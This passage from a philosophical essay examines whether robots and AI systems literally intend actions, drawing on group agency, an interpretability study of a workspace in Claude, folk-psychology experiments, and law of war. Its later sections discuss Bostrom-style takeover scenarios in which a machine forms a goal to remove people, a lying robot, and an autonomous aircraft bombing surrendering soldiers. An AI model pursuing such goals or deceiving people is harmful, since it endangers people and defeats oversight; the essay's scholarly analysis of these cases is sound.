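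His guess in favour of the robot does not extend to B, which can't hold a conversation or make a cup of tea. Equating minds with feeling also needs an argument in the case of intention. Fear without any feeling does sound like a contradiction, but intention seems different. Pain has a characteristic feel, but intending to leave on Tuesday may not, and someone can go on intending it all weekend without thinking about it.

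### Intentions that nobody is aware of

People also act on intentions without being aware of them at the time. A driver deep in conversation may make the usual left turn on her way home. Movements can even rely on information that differs from what the person consciously sees. In 1995 Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues used an illusion that makes one disc look larger than another of the same size. The illusion affected people's judgments of the discs' sizes more than how wide they opened their fingers to pick one up, though later researchers have disputed how large the difference is.

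These cases show that intentions can guide action without awareness, but not that a system could intend without ever being conscious of anything. The driver could say where she was going if her passenger asked, and the people in the experiment knew they were reaching for a disc. Freud's patients are a harder case for Searle, if Freud was right that some of their intentions were hidden because they could not bear to face them, but they were still conscious people.

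Groups such as armies and the companies that courts fine for fraud provide a better test, because they have no experiences of their own. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that reports of what a group intends are often more than shorthand for what its members intend. Suppose three officers must decide whether to attack the road. They agree that they should attack only if trucks will use it tonight and no prisoners will be aboard.

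| | Will trucks come? | Free of prisoners? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captain | Yes | No | No |
| Lieutenant | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officers vote on every question, the group contradicts itself by accepting both conditions for attacking but deciding not to attack. To avoid this, it might let the votes on the two conditions decide. The group then plans an attack that two of its three members oppose. It may assign tasks, reject conflicting operations and keep to the plan when an officer is replaced. On List and Pettit's account, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both.

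So something can apparently intend an attack without being conscious itself. Searle's supporters can fairly reply that the officers are conscious. They understand the words in the plan and would notice if it made no sense. Without them, the plan would be only marks on paper. B is different because no conscious person takes part in its search. Groups therefore show that something can have an intention without being conscious itself, but they don't show that intentions can exist where no one is conscious.

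### A workspace inside a language model

In 1995 Ned Block distinguished two things that people call consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. It is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Searle and Harnad were concerned with phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is easier to test for, and in 2026 researchers at Anthropic found something much like it in Claude.

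According to global workspace theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work without awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of them at once. Drawing on this theory, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a counterpart in a language model. They measured how small changes in the model's activations affect its chance of saying a given word, then or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. This gave them, for each word, a pattern that disposes the model to say it if the occasion arises. At most a few dozen of these patterns are strongly active at any moment, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

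The patterns helped determine both what Claude wrote and which option it chose. As in the earlier test with the rabbit, Claude planned its rhymes in advance. After "The soldier marched into the night", it was going to end the next line with "the coming fight", but when the researchers swapped the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", it wrote "morning light". In another test, they gave Claude a record of choices between A and B and told it that the latest result had made it happy or sad. Patterns for words like "repeat" or "switch" became active before it answered. When the researchers swapped these patterns between the happy and sad cases, Claude's choice reversed in both.

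That is the closest anyone has come to finding a state in a machine that the machine can report, and that both represents what to do and determines what it then does. It strengthens C's case on self-knowledge, which had been patchy. But much of what Claude does bypasses these patterns. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, wrote in Spanish. If C had practised firing at trucks often enough, it might fire at them without a plan it could report, as a well-drilled soldier might.

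The method also finds single words but not how they fit together. If "truck", "driver" and "fire" were all active in C, engineers could not tell whether C meant to hit the driver or only the truck. Claude's workspace may be verbal because Claude's only actions are words. Gurnee and colleagues expect that a model with other kinds of output might have different content in its workspace, so C's workspace could include movements that no word describes.

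*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes no position on whether Claude experiences anything. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) disagree about how much the finding implies. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, hold that information entering the workspace is the same thing as someone being conscious of it. They see many ingredients of consciousness in Claude, but also large gaps. It has no body that can signal pleasure or pain, no lasting memory of events, and no activity of its own when it has no input. C has a body and could have ongoing activity if it ran continuously, but a temperature sensor does not make a body able to feel pain.

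Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long call the result the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the inner mechanisms of language models, but they remain highly uncertain whether the models have conscious experience. Scientists built theories like this one to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others, so the theories can leave out anything that all the people in the experiments had in common. For example, they all had living cells, and experience might require those. Life could then matter to intention, but only if intention requires experience.

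### Cats, infants and robots

A good account of intention should fit the cases people are fairly sure about. Most people would say a cat stalking a bird intends to catch it. By about nine months, infants pull a cloth towards them to get the toy lying on it, which looks like a simple plan. Newborns don't seem to plan anything.

| | Alive? | Has experiences? | Can report a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
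| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Few people think so | No |
| Newborn | Yes | Very probably | No |
| Infant pulling the cloth | Yes | Very probably | No |
| Cat stalking a bird | Yes | Very probably | No |
| B | No | No known reason to think so | It can look up its goal |
| C | No | Unknown | Sometimes |

Being able to report a plan in words can't be necessary for intention, or the cat and the infant would have no intentions. The workspace finding is therefore evidence for intention in C, but a machine could have intentions without a workspace. The cat and the infant are alive, but so is the bacterium, so being alive is far from sufficient. Conscious experience is a better criterion because it separates the cat from the bacterium, but it doesn't separate the newborn from the older infant. The ability to plan separates both pairs.

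Requiring experience and requiring only planning lead to different answers mainly for B and for groups, which are the cases people argue about. If intending requires experience, B's plan is not an intention, even though it settles what B does, and an army intends to attack only through the people in it. There can be an intention to kill where no one feels or understands anything if planning is enough. Neither result is absurd. The arguments from life give little reason to deny that B can intend an attack. Searle's weaker claim gives more reason, but it assumes that something with no possibility of consciousness is not a mind, and neither he nor his critics have explained why.

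## Do people speak literally when they say that a robot intends something?

People say that robots plan without first deciding whether robots feel anything. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare the mental abilities of thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot. On average, people gave the robot almost no ability to feel hunger, fear or pain, but a moderate ability to plan, remember and control itself. They may have been speaking loosely, but if they meant this literally, planning in the everyday sense does not require experience, and Searle's view that it does departs from ordinary usage.

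### Literal, metaphorical and thinner senses

Someone who says that whales are fish is using the words in their ordinary, literal sense, and is wrong. Romeo is speaking figuratively when he says that Juliet is the sun, so he isn't making a mistake about astronomy.

One way to tell whether a speaker means "intends" literally is to see whether she would take it back when questioned. Suppose a spotter reports, "The robot intends to come round the far side", and an officer asks whether it really intends anything. If she was speaking metaphorically, she will say that it doesn't, and that she only meant it was heading that way. If she was using "intends" as she would of a soldier, she will say yes. She might also say, "Yes, in the sense in which machines do", meaning that it has a stored plan. That sense is literal but implies less than "intends" does when applied to a person. "Memory" acquired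 a similar sense when engineers applied it to computers. People who say that a laptop has memory are speaking literally, but they don't mean that it recalls past experiences as a person does.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks that both alternatives to the ordinary sense are overused. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she discusses research papers in which biologists write that fruit flies make decisions and neurons have preferences. In *1. The Problem*, she explains her view, Literalism, that these words refer to the same thing in flies as in people. She compares the change now under way in psychology to the one in chemistry after the periodic table, when scientists gained objective criteria for sorting substances. People once took the human mind as the standard for what counts as deciding, but she thinks it is becoming one case among many.

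Part of her argument relies on mathematical models that fit several species. In the drift-diffusion model of quick choices, evidence builds up at an average rate *v* towards the correct answer, with random noise of size *s*, until it reaches a threshold *a* for one answer or the other. The probability of a correct choice is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*/*s*²))

If *a* and *s* are both 1, strong evidence (*v* = 1) leads to the correct choice about 88% of the time, and weak evidence (*v* = 0.2) about 60% of the time. Weak evidence also takes longer to reach a threshold. A soldier judging whether a distant shape is a truck will be slower and less accurate in fog, and the same is true of a fly choosing between two smells of nearly equal strength. Since one model fits both, Figdor sees no reason to say that only the soldier decides.

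Literalism is a claim about meaning, so it leaves open whether any particular fly decides anything. Figdor writes in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that she limits it to living things only because of the present evidence, and that advances in artificial intelligence may soon remove the limit. She also expects science to drop some psychological words, just as orichalcum, a metal in ancient writings, never got a place in the periodic table. "Intends" could be one of them, because psychologists have no model of intending as well established as the drift-diffusion model of choice. Cohen and Levesque's definition is precise enough to be a candidate, but they based it on philosophical analysis rather than measurements of people.

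Many readers find Literalism hard to accept. In *Pieces of Mind*, a review of the book, Smortchkova expects most people to suspect a category mistake, which means applying a word to the wrong kind of thing, as in "The number seven is green". A reader of Figdor's blog preferred to call such uses metaphors, like "grasping" an idea. Figdor replied that this objection assumes what it needs to prove, that the word's meaning excludes everything but people.

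Figdor takes the thinner sense more seriously. On that view, "decides", when said of flies, refers only to a pattern of behaviour or to a weaker relative of what people do. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she asks what justifies reserving the full sense for humans. A mantis shrimp's eyes are very different from ours, but we don't conclude that it sees only in a weaker sense. This is a good reply to anyone whose only reason is that the human case is the familiar one. For robots, though, people have offered other reasons, such as that they lack experience or purposes of their own. The history of "memory" also shows that a thinner sense can become established without anyone justifying it.

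### A decision or a discovery?

Hilary Putnam thought that in some cases there is nothing to discover. In *Robots* (1964), he imagined a robot called Oscar whose inner states are related to one another, to his senses and to his behaviour exactly as a correct psychology says a person's are. He asked whether Oscar is conscious, and argued as follows.

1. Suppose robots like Oscar build robots of their own and know everything about how these work, physically and psychologically.
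2. Robot philosophers ask whether the new robots are conscious.
3. From outside, we can see that they have no further fact to find. They can only decide whether to treat the new robots as fellow speakers of their language.
4. We are in the same position with regard to Oscar.

Putnam concluded that "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false until people decide whether to count the robot Oscar as conscious. In the meantime, he put Oscar's "sensations" in what he called "raised-eyebrow quotes". He favoured counting Oscar as conscious, because he thought discriminating by the hardness of someone's parts was as silly as discriminating by skin colour. In a reply, the philosopher Rogers Albritton thought Putnam was too ready to give robots the vote.

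The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is doubtful for pain. If damage hurts the new robots, the robot philosophers have missed something, and nothing they decide will stop it hurting. The step is more plausible for intention, if someone can know all about a system's goals, plans and reasoning and still be unsure only about which word to use. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) makes a similar point about C3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*. What he says he will do matches what he then does, so people who ignored his statements would be worse off. A philosopher who objects that C3PO can't mean what he says if he feels nothing may only be deciding to use "means what it says" in a way that requires feeling.

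Neither argument gives much support for saying literally that the armed robot intends something, because Oscar has the whole of human psychology and B has very little of it. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", required much less of a machine. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that people may legitimately ascribe a belief or an intention to a machine if the ascription gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful if it helps people to understand, predict or repair the machine. He wanted to judge each mental quality separately, so a machine could have beliefs without having humour or love.

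One of his examples is a shared computer that won't run a user's program. The user can ask whether the system believes that he has used up his quota or that he doesn't want to run anything, and he can test these guesses without knowing much about how the system works. An engineer could treat B the same way. If B fires at the wooden dummy, she can start by supposing that it falsely believed the dummy was a truck, and so check the detector rather than the route planner.

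McCarthy was more cautious about intentions. He was tempted to say that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise, but he resisted and suggested that several versions of intention might have to exist side by side. He was right to hesitate. The nervous recruit may expect to open fire too early and believe that she could hold her fire, yet she doesn't intend to fire early. McCarthy noted that the philosopher David Armstrong wanted to add a commitment to performing the action one way or another, which would exclude her case. B's goal includes something like that commitment, so an officer who hears that B intends to reach the ridge learns much of what he would learn from hearing the same about the soldier, including that a blocked track won't stop it.

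### A person and a robot in the kitchen

McCarthy and Putnam were arguing about how people ought to talk, and psychologists have since tested how people actually do. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017), 90 university students in Sweden rated how intentional eight behaviours were on a scale from 1 to 7. Each behaviour was presented with a sentence and a photograph, and showed somebody called Ellis doing something in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor, baking a fantastic cake, breaking a glass or lying about having cooked dinner. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43.

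| Average rating for "intentional" | Woman | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| All eight behaviours | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Four desirable behaviours | 5.40 | 5.00 |
| Four undesirable behaviours | 2.88 | 3.32 |

The two overall averages are almost identical, and Thellman and colleagues concluded that the students took a very similar intentional stance towards the robot and the woman. But the averages are this close because two differences cancel out. The students rated the robot's good deeds as less intentional than the woman's, and its bad deeds and mishaps as somewhat more intentional. (The paper is inconsistent about the mishaps. The figures in the last row follow from the other averages and agree with the version in its discussion.) The students also rated the robot as having less control over what it did, at 4.08 against 4.61 for the woman.

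It is odd to think that a robot has less control than a woman but breaks a glass more intentionally. One possible explanation is that some students took "intentional" to mean "as programmed" when the subject was a robot. Thellman and colleagues admit that words like "intention" may have changed meaning between the two groups, though they started by assuming they had not. If the meanings did change, the matching averages are not evidence that people apply one concept to both robots and humans.

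### Did the robot cheat at cards?

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short picture stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mental and a mechanical description of what iCub did. In one, iCub leans towards its opponent's cards during a game while she looks away. The mental description was "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at the opponent's cards", and the mechanical one said that it had briefly lost its balance. Participants favoured the mechanical descriptions overall, but they also chose a substantial number of mental ones.

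This was an early result, and later work has mostly refined the test or looked for things that shift the answers. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) revised the test in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* and checked its reliability in two studies. In other experiments from the same group, people chose more mental descriptions if they believed that the robot had shared an experience with them, such as watching a video (2022), or if they had encountered robots in stories with a moral theme (2024). People also attribute intentions to machines that don't have a human shape. In 2007 Kazunori Terada and colleagues found that people were more likely to explain a motorised wheelchair's behaviour in terms of intentions when it reacted to events than when it moved in a fixed rhythm. The tracked robot in the valley, which responds to rockfalls, would probably have the same effect.

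Edoardo Datteri, a philosopher of science in Milan, doubts in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (2026) that such questionnaires measure what they are meant to. Someone may choose the sentence about cheating without believing that iCub wanted to cheat, or avoid it for fear of looking naive. The mechanical sentences are also less mechanical than they seem. For example, "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements" plausibly implies an inner state that represents where the hand is. Marchesi and colleagues found this problem while preparing the test, when they asked 14 philosophy graduates to rate the sentences, without the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, and the team rewrote 15 pairs.

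Datteri's main criticism is that the intentional stance also requires people to assume that the robot will act rationally, which the questionnaires don't test. Someone could think that a robot wants to reach the kitchen and still expect it to drive the wrong way. He suggests adapting a 1995 experiment in which György Gergely and colleagues showed twelve-month-old infants a ball going round an obstacle to reach a certain place. Once the obstacle was gone, the infants were more surprised when the ball made the same detour than when it took the new, straight path. In the valley, experimenters could show people the robot going round the rockfall, then clear the rocks and ask which way it will go next time. The answers would show what people expect of the robot without anyone having to use the word "intends".

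Another difficulty is that robots can now describe themselves. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) presents a test platform built around a simulated wheeled robot. A language model describes each trip in terms of beliefs and intentions, purposes, or mechanical operations, while the robot's movements stay the same. Viewers can watch from above or from the front. The body doesn't vary, because the team chose one that doesn't look human. They published sample conversations but no results from participants.

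In one sample, when a user remarked that the robot looked dirty, it answered that it needed a wash, although a simulated robot can't get dirty. The mechanical style was no more reliable. On the way to a bookshelf at the map position (−1.56, −1.59), the robot reported sending those two numbers to its motors as speeds. The language model generated this report just as it generated the remark about washing, though people may trust the report because it sounds technical.

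### Machines that decide to kill

Judgements about kitchens and card games may not carry over to an attack. In 2019 Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz published three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. The strike would endanger a child, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system, depending on the version. Of the respondents, 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51% about the drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same standards to machines and people, and more than 80% said that the strike should go ahead. They distributed blame differently, though, apparently because they saw the pilot more readily than the machines as part of a chain of command that could justify the choice.

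The agreement about standards is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison left out about half of the people asked about the drone. Later studies are larger, but their results are also mixed. In 2025 Malle and colleagues reported thirteen studies with 7,670 participants, using versions of the dilemma in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. People again held humans and robots to broadly similar standards, but they blamed robots more than humans for failing to act. In a 2024 study about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime, Markus Christen and Michael Kneer found considerable willingness among people in the United States, Japan and Germany to hold the weapon itself morally responsible.

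Blame is indirect evidence about intention, because people also blame one another for carelessness. In 2021, Michael Stuart and Kneer asked 513 participants directly about the mental states of a person, an organisation or a robot that knowingly ran the risk of causing serious harm. The participants attributed knowledge and a desire to cause harm to all three to a similar degree. They could also choose to say that the robot "knew" in quotation marks, much like Putnam's raised eyebrows, rather than that it knew, but they were generally unwilling to do so. In another 2021 experiment, Kneer found that people attributed an intention to deceive to a lying robot about as readily as to a lying person.

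This is the best evidence so far that people are not speaking metaphorically, but they could still mean something weaker by "intend" than they do when they talk about a person. Someone who says that a laptop has memory wouldn't put "memory" in quotation marks either, yet she doesn't think the laptop remembers things as she does. To find out which sense people have in mind, experimenters would have to ask them what they think the statement implies, for example whether a robot that intends to harm someone must be aware of what it is doing.

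### What the speaker may believe

The spotter who says "The robot intends to come round the far side" could hold any of several beliefs about the robot. In 2025 Datteri listed such attitudes, taking their names from debates about whether scientific theories are literally true. The table applies the list to the spotter's sentence.

| Attitude | What the spotter believes |
|---|---|
| Realism | The robot really has this intention |
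| Eliminativism | It has no such intention, and she says so for another reason, such as to hurry her unit |
| Reductionism | It is in some non-mental state, such as executing a stored route, that makes the sentence a reasonable thing to say |
| Fictionalism | It has this intention in a story or a game |
| Agnosticism | She has no belief about it either way |

An agnostic may also decide to talk of intentions because it helps her predict the robot, much as a mathematician assumes something for the sake of a proof. Datteri calls this instrumentalism and leaves it off the list because it is a decision, not a belief. He also questions the common claim that people attribute mental states to robots without taking any view on whether the states are real. It is hard to see how anyone could believe something non-literally, even though people can say things they don't mean literally. If the spotter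 believes that the robot intends to come round the far side, she is a realist, but a slider or a rating scale can't show whether she believes it.

Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer proposed in 2023 that people treat social robots as depictions of social beings, as they treat puppets and characters on stage. A child who chats with Kermit the Frog can see the cloth and may know about the hand inside, but she talks to the frog. On this view, someone who says a reception robot is pleased to see her is describing the character it portrays. This would explain why people greet a robot politely and then switch it off without qualms. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, think Dennett's distinction between the design stance and the intentional stance helps to solve the same puzzle. People can take the design stance towards the robot as an artefact and the intentional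 stance when they interact with it. They regard this as a way of understanding robots as interactive depictions.

The idea of depiction suits robots that engineers have given a face, a name and a manner. It suits the robot on the ridge much less well, because nobody designed that robot to portray anyone. A truck driver who shouts "It's trying to get behind us!" wants his passengers to expect fire from behind; he is not joining in a performance. If the robot turns out to be following a fixed patrol route, he was wrong in a way that a child talking to Kermit is not.

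### What usage can settle

How people talk is good evidence of what "intends" means, because words get their meaning from how people use them. If speakers freely apply the word to robots, refuse to weaken it, and draw the usual conclusions from it, then "The robot intends to attack" is a literal statement. The experiments support the first two conditions better than the third.

A statement that people mean literally may still be false. The researchers had posed the robot in the Swedish photographs. It had not baked a cake or told a lie, but the students still rated its behaviour as no less intentional than the woman's. Marchesi and colleagues likewise edited some of their pictures of iCub digitally. Photographs of version A on the ridge would look the same as photographs of version B, so people would presumably describe the two robots in the same way, although B has a plan and A has only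 a list of triggers.

However, engineers can learn from usage what to look for. In 1997, Malle and Joshua Knobe studied what people require before they call an action intentional and found five things: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to perform the action, the skill to perform it, and awareness of what one is doing while doing it. B has states that function as the first three, and it has the skill to drive and shoot. Awareness is the difficult requirement because it can mean two things. If it means having accurate information about one's current action and its goal, B meets the requirement whenever it looks up why it is climbing. If it means conscious awareness, there is no known reason to think that B meets it. Malle and Knobe's participants were judging people, who almost always have both kinds of awareness together, so their answers could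 not show which kind the everyday concept requires.

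## What follows for danger, blame and the law of war?

How much it matters whether a robot literally intends an attack depends on what someone wants to do with the answer. A driver on the valley road can decide to turn his truck round without knowing whether version B is aware of anything. To punish somebody for the driver's death, a court would have to settle much more, including what several people knew before he set out.

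### Searle on the robot uprising

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a machine far more intelligent than people might wipe them out while pursuing almost any goal. John Searle reviewed the book that October and thought the danger was unreal. His argument comes to this:

1. People fear a machine that sets out to destroy them from motives of its own.
2. Only a conscious being can have real motives.
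3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So no computer will set out to destroy anyone.

Searle made an exception for robots that a conscious person programs to kill every human they recognise, a case he found easy to imagine. He applied the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Searle's view, Deep Blue did not literally play chess because it was conscious of nothing, whereas Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing and that a knight threatened his queen.

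His critics mostly attack the first step. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI, answered him in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. In Bostrom's scenario, a machine without malice becomes very good at predicting events and ranking plans, and the highest-ranked plans treat people as resources or competition. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that such a machine could have "true intentionality", but that this seemed irrelevant to his concerns. MIRI asks readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a knight that can crush them. Those readers would care which outcomes Deep Blue promotes and how good it is at promoting them, not whether it fits a definition of "chess player".

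Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, argues against Searle that the danger lies in what a machine does. Google, for example, had to work hard to make its self-driving cars safe, whether or not they were conscious. Hibbard is right about the danger, but one of the remarks he quotes against Searle, that behaviour is "irrelevant" if the inner processes are wrong, was about how to build an artificial brain. The aim there is to reproduce a mind, not just to avoid harm.

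Häggström's *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* gives the most careful reply, because it grants Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle had conceded that a computer might duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. The computer would then contain structures that play the role of beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls z-beliefs and z-desires (*z* for "zombie"). A person can come to want to wipe out humanity, so a computer that duplicates her behaviour can form the corresponding z-desire, and it will act just as she would.

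Häggström also gives an example that needs no artificial brain: a chess program that tunes how it evaluates positions by playing huge numbers of games against itself. It may form a z-desire to place both rooks on the same file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Häggström sees no reason why a superintelligent program couldn't likewise form a z-desire to remove the people in its way.

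If Searle is right about consciousness, such a machine would not be malicious, but that does not rule out its killing everyone. His exception for programmed killers concedes that a machine without motives can kill, so he must also claim that a machine without a mind can't arrive at a destructive goal that nobody gave it. The chess program and the video-game program that ran to the right instead of going for the coin both count against that claim.

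His critics have shown that a machine need not be conscious to be dangerous, but not that a superintelligent machine would try to destroy humanity. The chess program's preference about rooks was a means to winning, which its programmers wanted. The claim that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would choose mass killing as a means rests on Bostrom's arguments about planning and resources, which need their own defence.

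Intention is still relevant to how dangerous a robot is. MIRI mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because of defective code. The code did no planning, and version A could cause a similar disaster. A driver can stop A by blocking its track in a way that its list of responses doesn't cover, whereas B will look for another way up. But A will fire at trucks that have already broken down, and B won't. The driver can therefore use commitment and planning, two of the marks of intention, to predict what a robot will do and protect himself. He would have the same reasons for caution whether or not B felt anything.

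### A war crime with nobody to blame

Assigning blame takes more than predicting what a machine will do next. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned. It knows the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would immediately face war crimes charges.

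Sparrow considers who could be held responsible and rejects each candidate. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

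Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow argues that this is unfair if the machine, unlike a shell, really chooses its own targets, because the officer did not control those choices. That leaves the machine, which Sparrow thinks nobody can punish. Because he also holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

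Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias applied to learning machines in 2004. Sparrow illustrates it with child soldiers. They make many of their own decisions, so their commanders don't fully control them, but the children don't understand enough about right and wrong to bear full responsibility. He expects advanced weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

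The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. If an officer orders a soldier to shoot prisoners and she obeys, both are guilty, and her guilt doesn't reduce his. The comparison with children also supports a different conclusion from Sparrow's. Most people would blame a commander who gives a twelve-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village, partly *because* the commander can't control what the child will do there.

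Sparrow could answer that the commander is responsible for sending the child, not for each killing. That may be true, but sending the child is itself a grave wrong. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than he suggests, though it remains where an officer tested the machine, restricted its use and had no reason to expect what it did. Sparrow accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical. Whether that would be typical of autonomous weapons depends on how predictable they are, which engineers can measure.

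### What blame requires besides intention

Even if B did intend to attack, in any sense of the word, it wouldn't follow that anyone could blame B. Blame usually requires that someone understood why the act was wrong and could have acted on that understanding. Adults excuse a seven-year-old who breaks a window on purpose, because he doesn't properly understand why it is wrong. The soldier can see that her order is criminal and refuse it. B's program can reject an order that conflicts with a stored rule, but it can't question the rule, and nothing in B represents why the rule matters.

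C is a less clear case. A network trained on human writing can explain at length why killing prisoners is wrong. To find out whether the explanation affects what C does, engineers could test whether C refuses criminal orders unlike any in its training, even when refusing means failing the mission. If it did so reliably, C would have at least the behavioral part of moral understanding. Whether wrongs would matter to C is a separate question, which Keshet raised about meaning in general.

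Sparrow adds that blaming someone makes sense only if it is possible to punish him. He considers whether an army could punish a very advanced robot by docking any wages it earned, confining it, sending electric shocks through the sensors with which it detects damage, or destroying it. He argues that none of these is a punishment unless the robot suffers in a way that we would take seriously. If it later turned out to be innocent, for instance, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. A robot like that would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so armies would lose one of their main reasons for sending robots in place of soldiers.

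The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy took the opposite view in "The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities" (2010). He argued that an artificial system could meet both the physical and the mental requirements of a crime, and that ordinary punishments have counterparts for machines. Deleting the software would be equivalent to execution, and taking it out of service for a fixed time would be equivalent to imprisonment. The legal treatment of companies seems to support him, since courts fine companies even though they can't suffer.

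However, a fine on a company falls on people, who can then change how it behaves. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, points out that legal theories explain a company's guilt by what people did and wanted, either when acting on its behalf or when organising it badly. B has no human members, and a fine on B would fall on the army that owns it.

Hallevy's sentences could still do some good. If engineers trained C with a large penalty for firing at people who surrender, C would fire at them less often. But engineers would make the same correction if C had fired because of a faulty camera, so the correction does not treat C as guilty. Christina Mulligan argued in "Revenge Against Robots" (2018) that harming a robot might also give its victims some satisfaction. Sparrow had already accepted that harming a robot might satisfy a need for revenge, but denied that this makes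 it punishment. Medieval courts tried animals for injuring people, and some of the victims' families may have felt better afterwards, but that is no evidence that the animals deserved punishment.

### Acting for the right reasons

In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised another objection, which would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group. His country enters a just war against them, and he enlists. He obeys every rule and shoots only legitimate targets, but he kills out of hatred. Many people find something wrong with sending him, although a better soldier would have fired the same shots. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser explain this by saying that a person who kills in war should do so for the right reasons. They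 argue that machines can't do this because machines can't act for reasons at all.

The claim that machines act for no reasons is hasty. B fires in order to stop trucks, as the tests of Ward and colleagues show, and Butlin argues that some systems trained by reward can act for reasons in a fairly full sense. But the objection does not need that claim. Suppose B holds its fire because a message reports prisoners aboard. Its program matches the message to an exception and cancels the plan. The prisoners' lives are the engineers' reason for writing the exception, and B would have cancelled the plan just as readily for a cargo of furniture if the engineers had written an exception for furniture instead.

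It is less clear how much this matters. A civilian whom B spares is as safe as one whom the soldier spares out of compassion, and if robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, that would be a strong reason to prefer them. No one objects that a guided missile has no good reasons for hitting a bridge, because the officer who fired it had reasons and the missile carried out his decision. The objection is therefore strongest when a robot decides something that no person has decided. Lawyers who study autonomous weapons make much the same distinction.

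### Intent and knowledge in the law of war

A crime normally consists of an act and a state of mind. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person is guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule sets a different requirement. He intends his conduct if he means to engage in it. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

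Article 30 defines intent more broadly than the philosophical accounts do. Bratman's Strategic Bomber knows that the blast will reach the children, so he intends their deaths under Article 30, as a consequence, but not on Bratman's account. That doesn't automatically make him a war criminal, because he aims at a military target, and his guilt depends on whether he knew that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. The Terror Bomber commits a different crime, intentionally directing an attack against civilians.

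The court can try only human beings, so it could not convict B, whatever B's inner states were. Lawyers have instead worried that it could not convict anyone else either. The usual worry, as Gaeta describes it, is that if nobody can foresee everything a learning weapon will do, its user may lack the knowledge that the crime requires.

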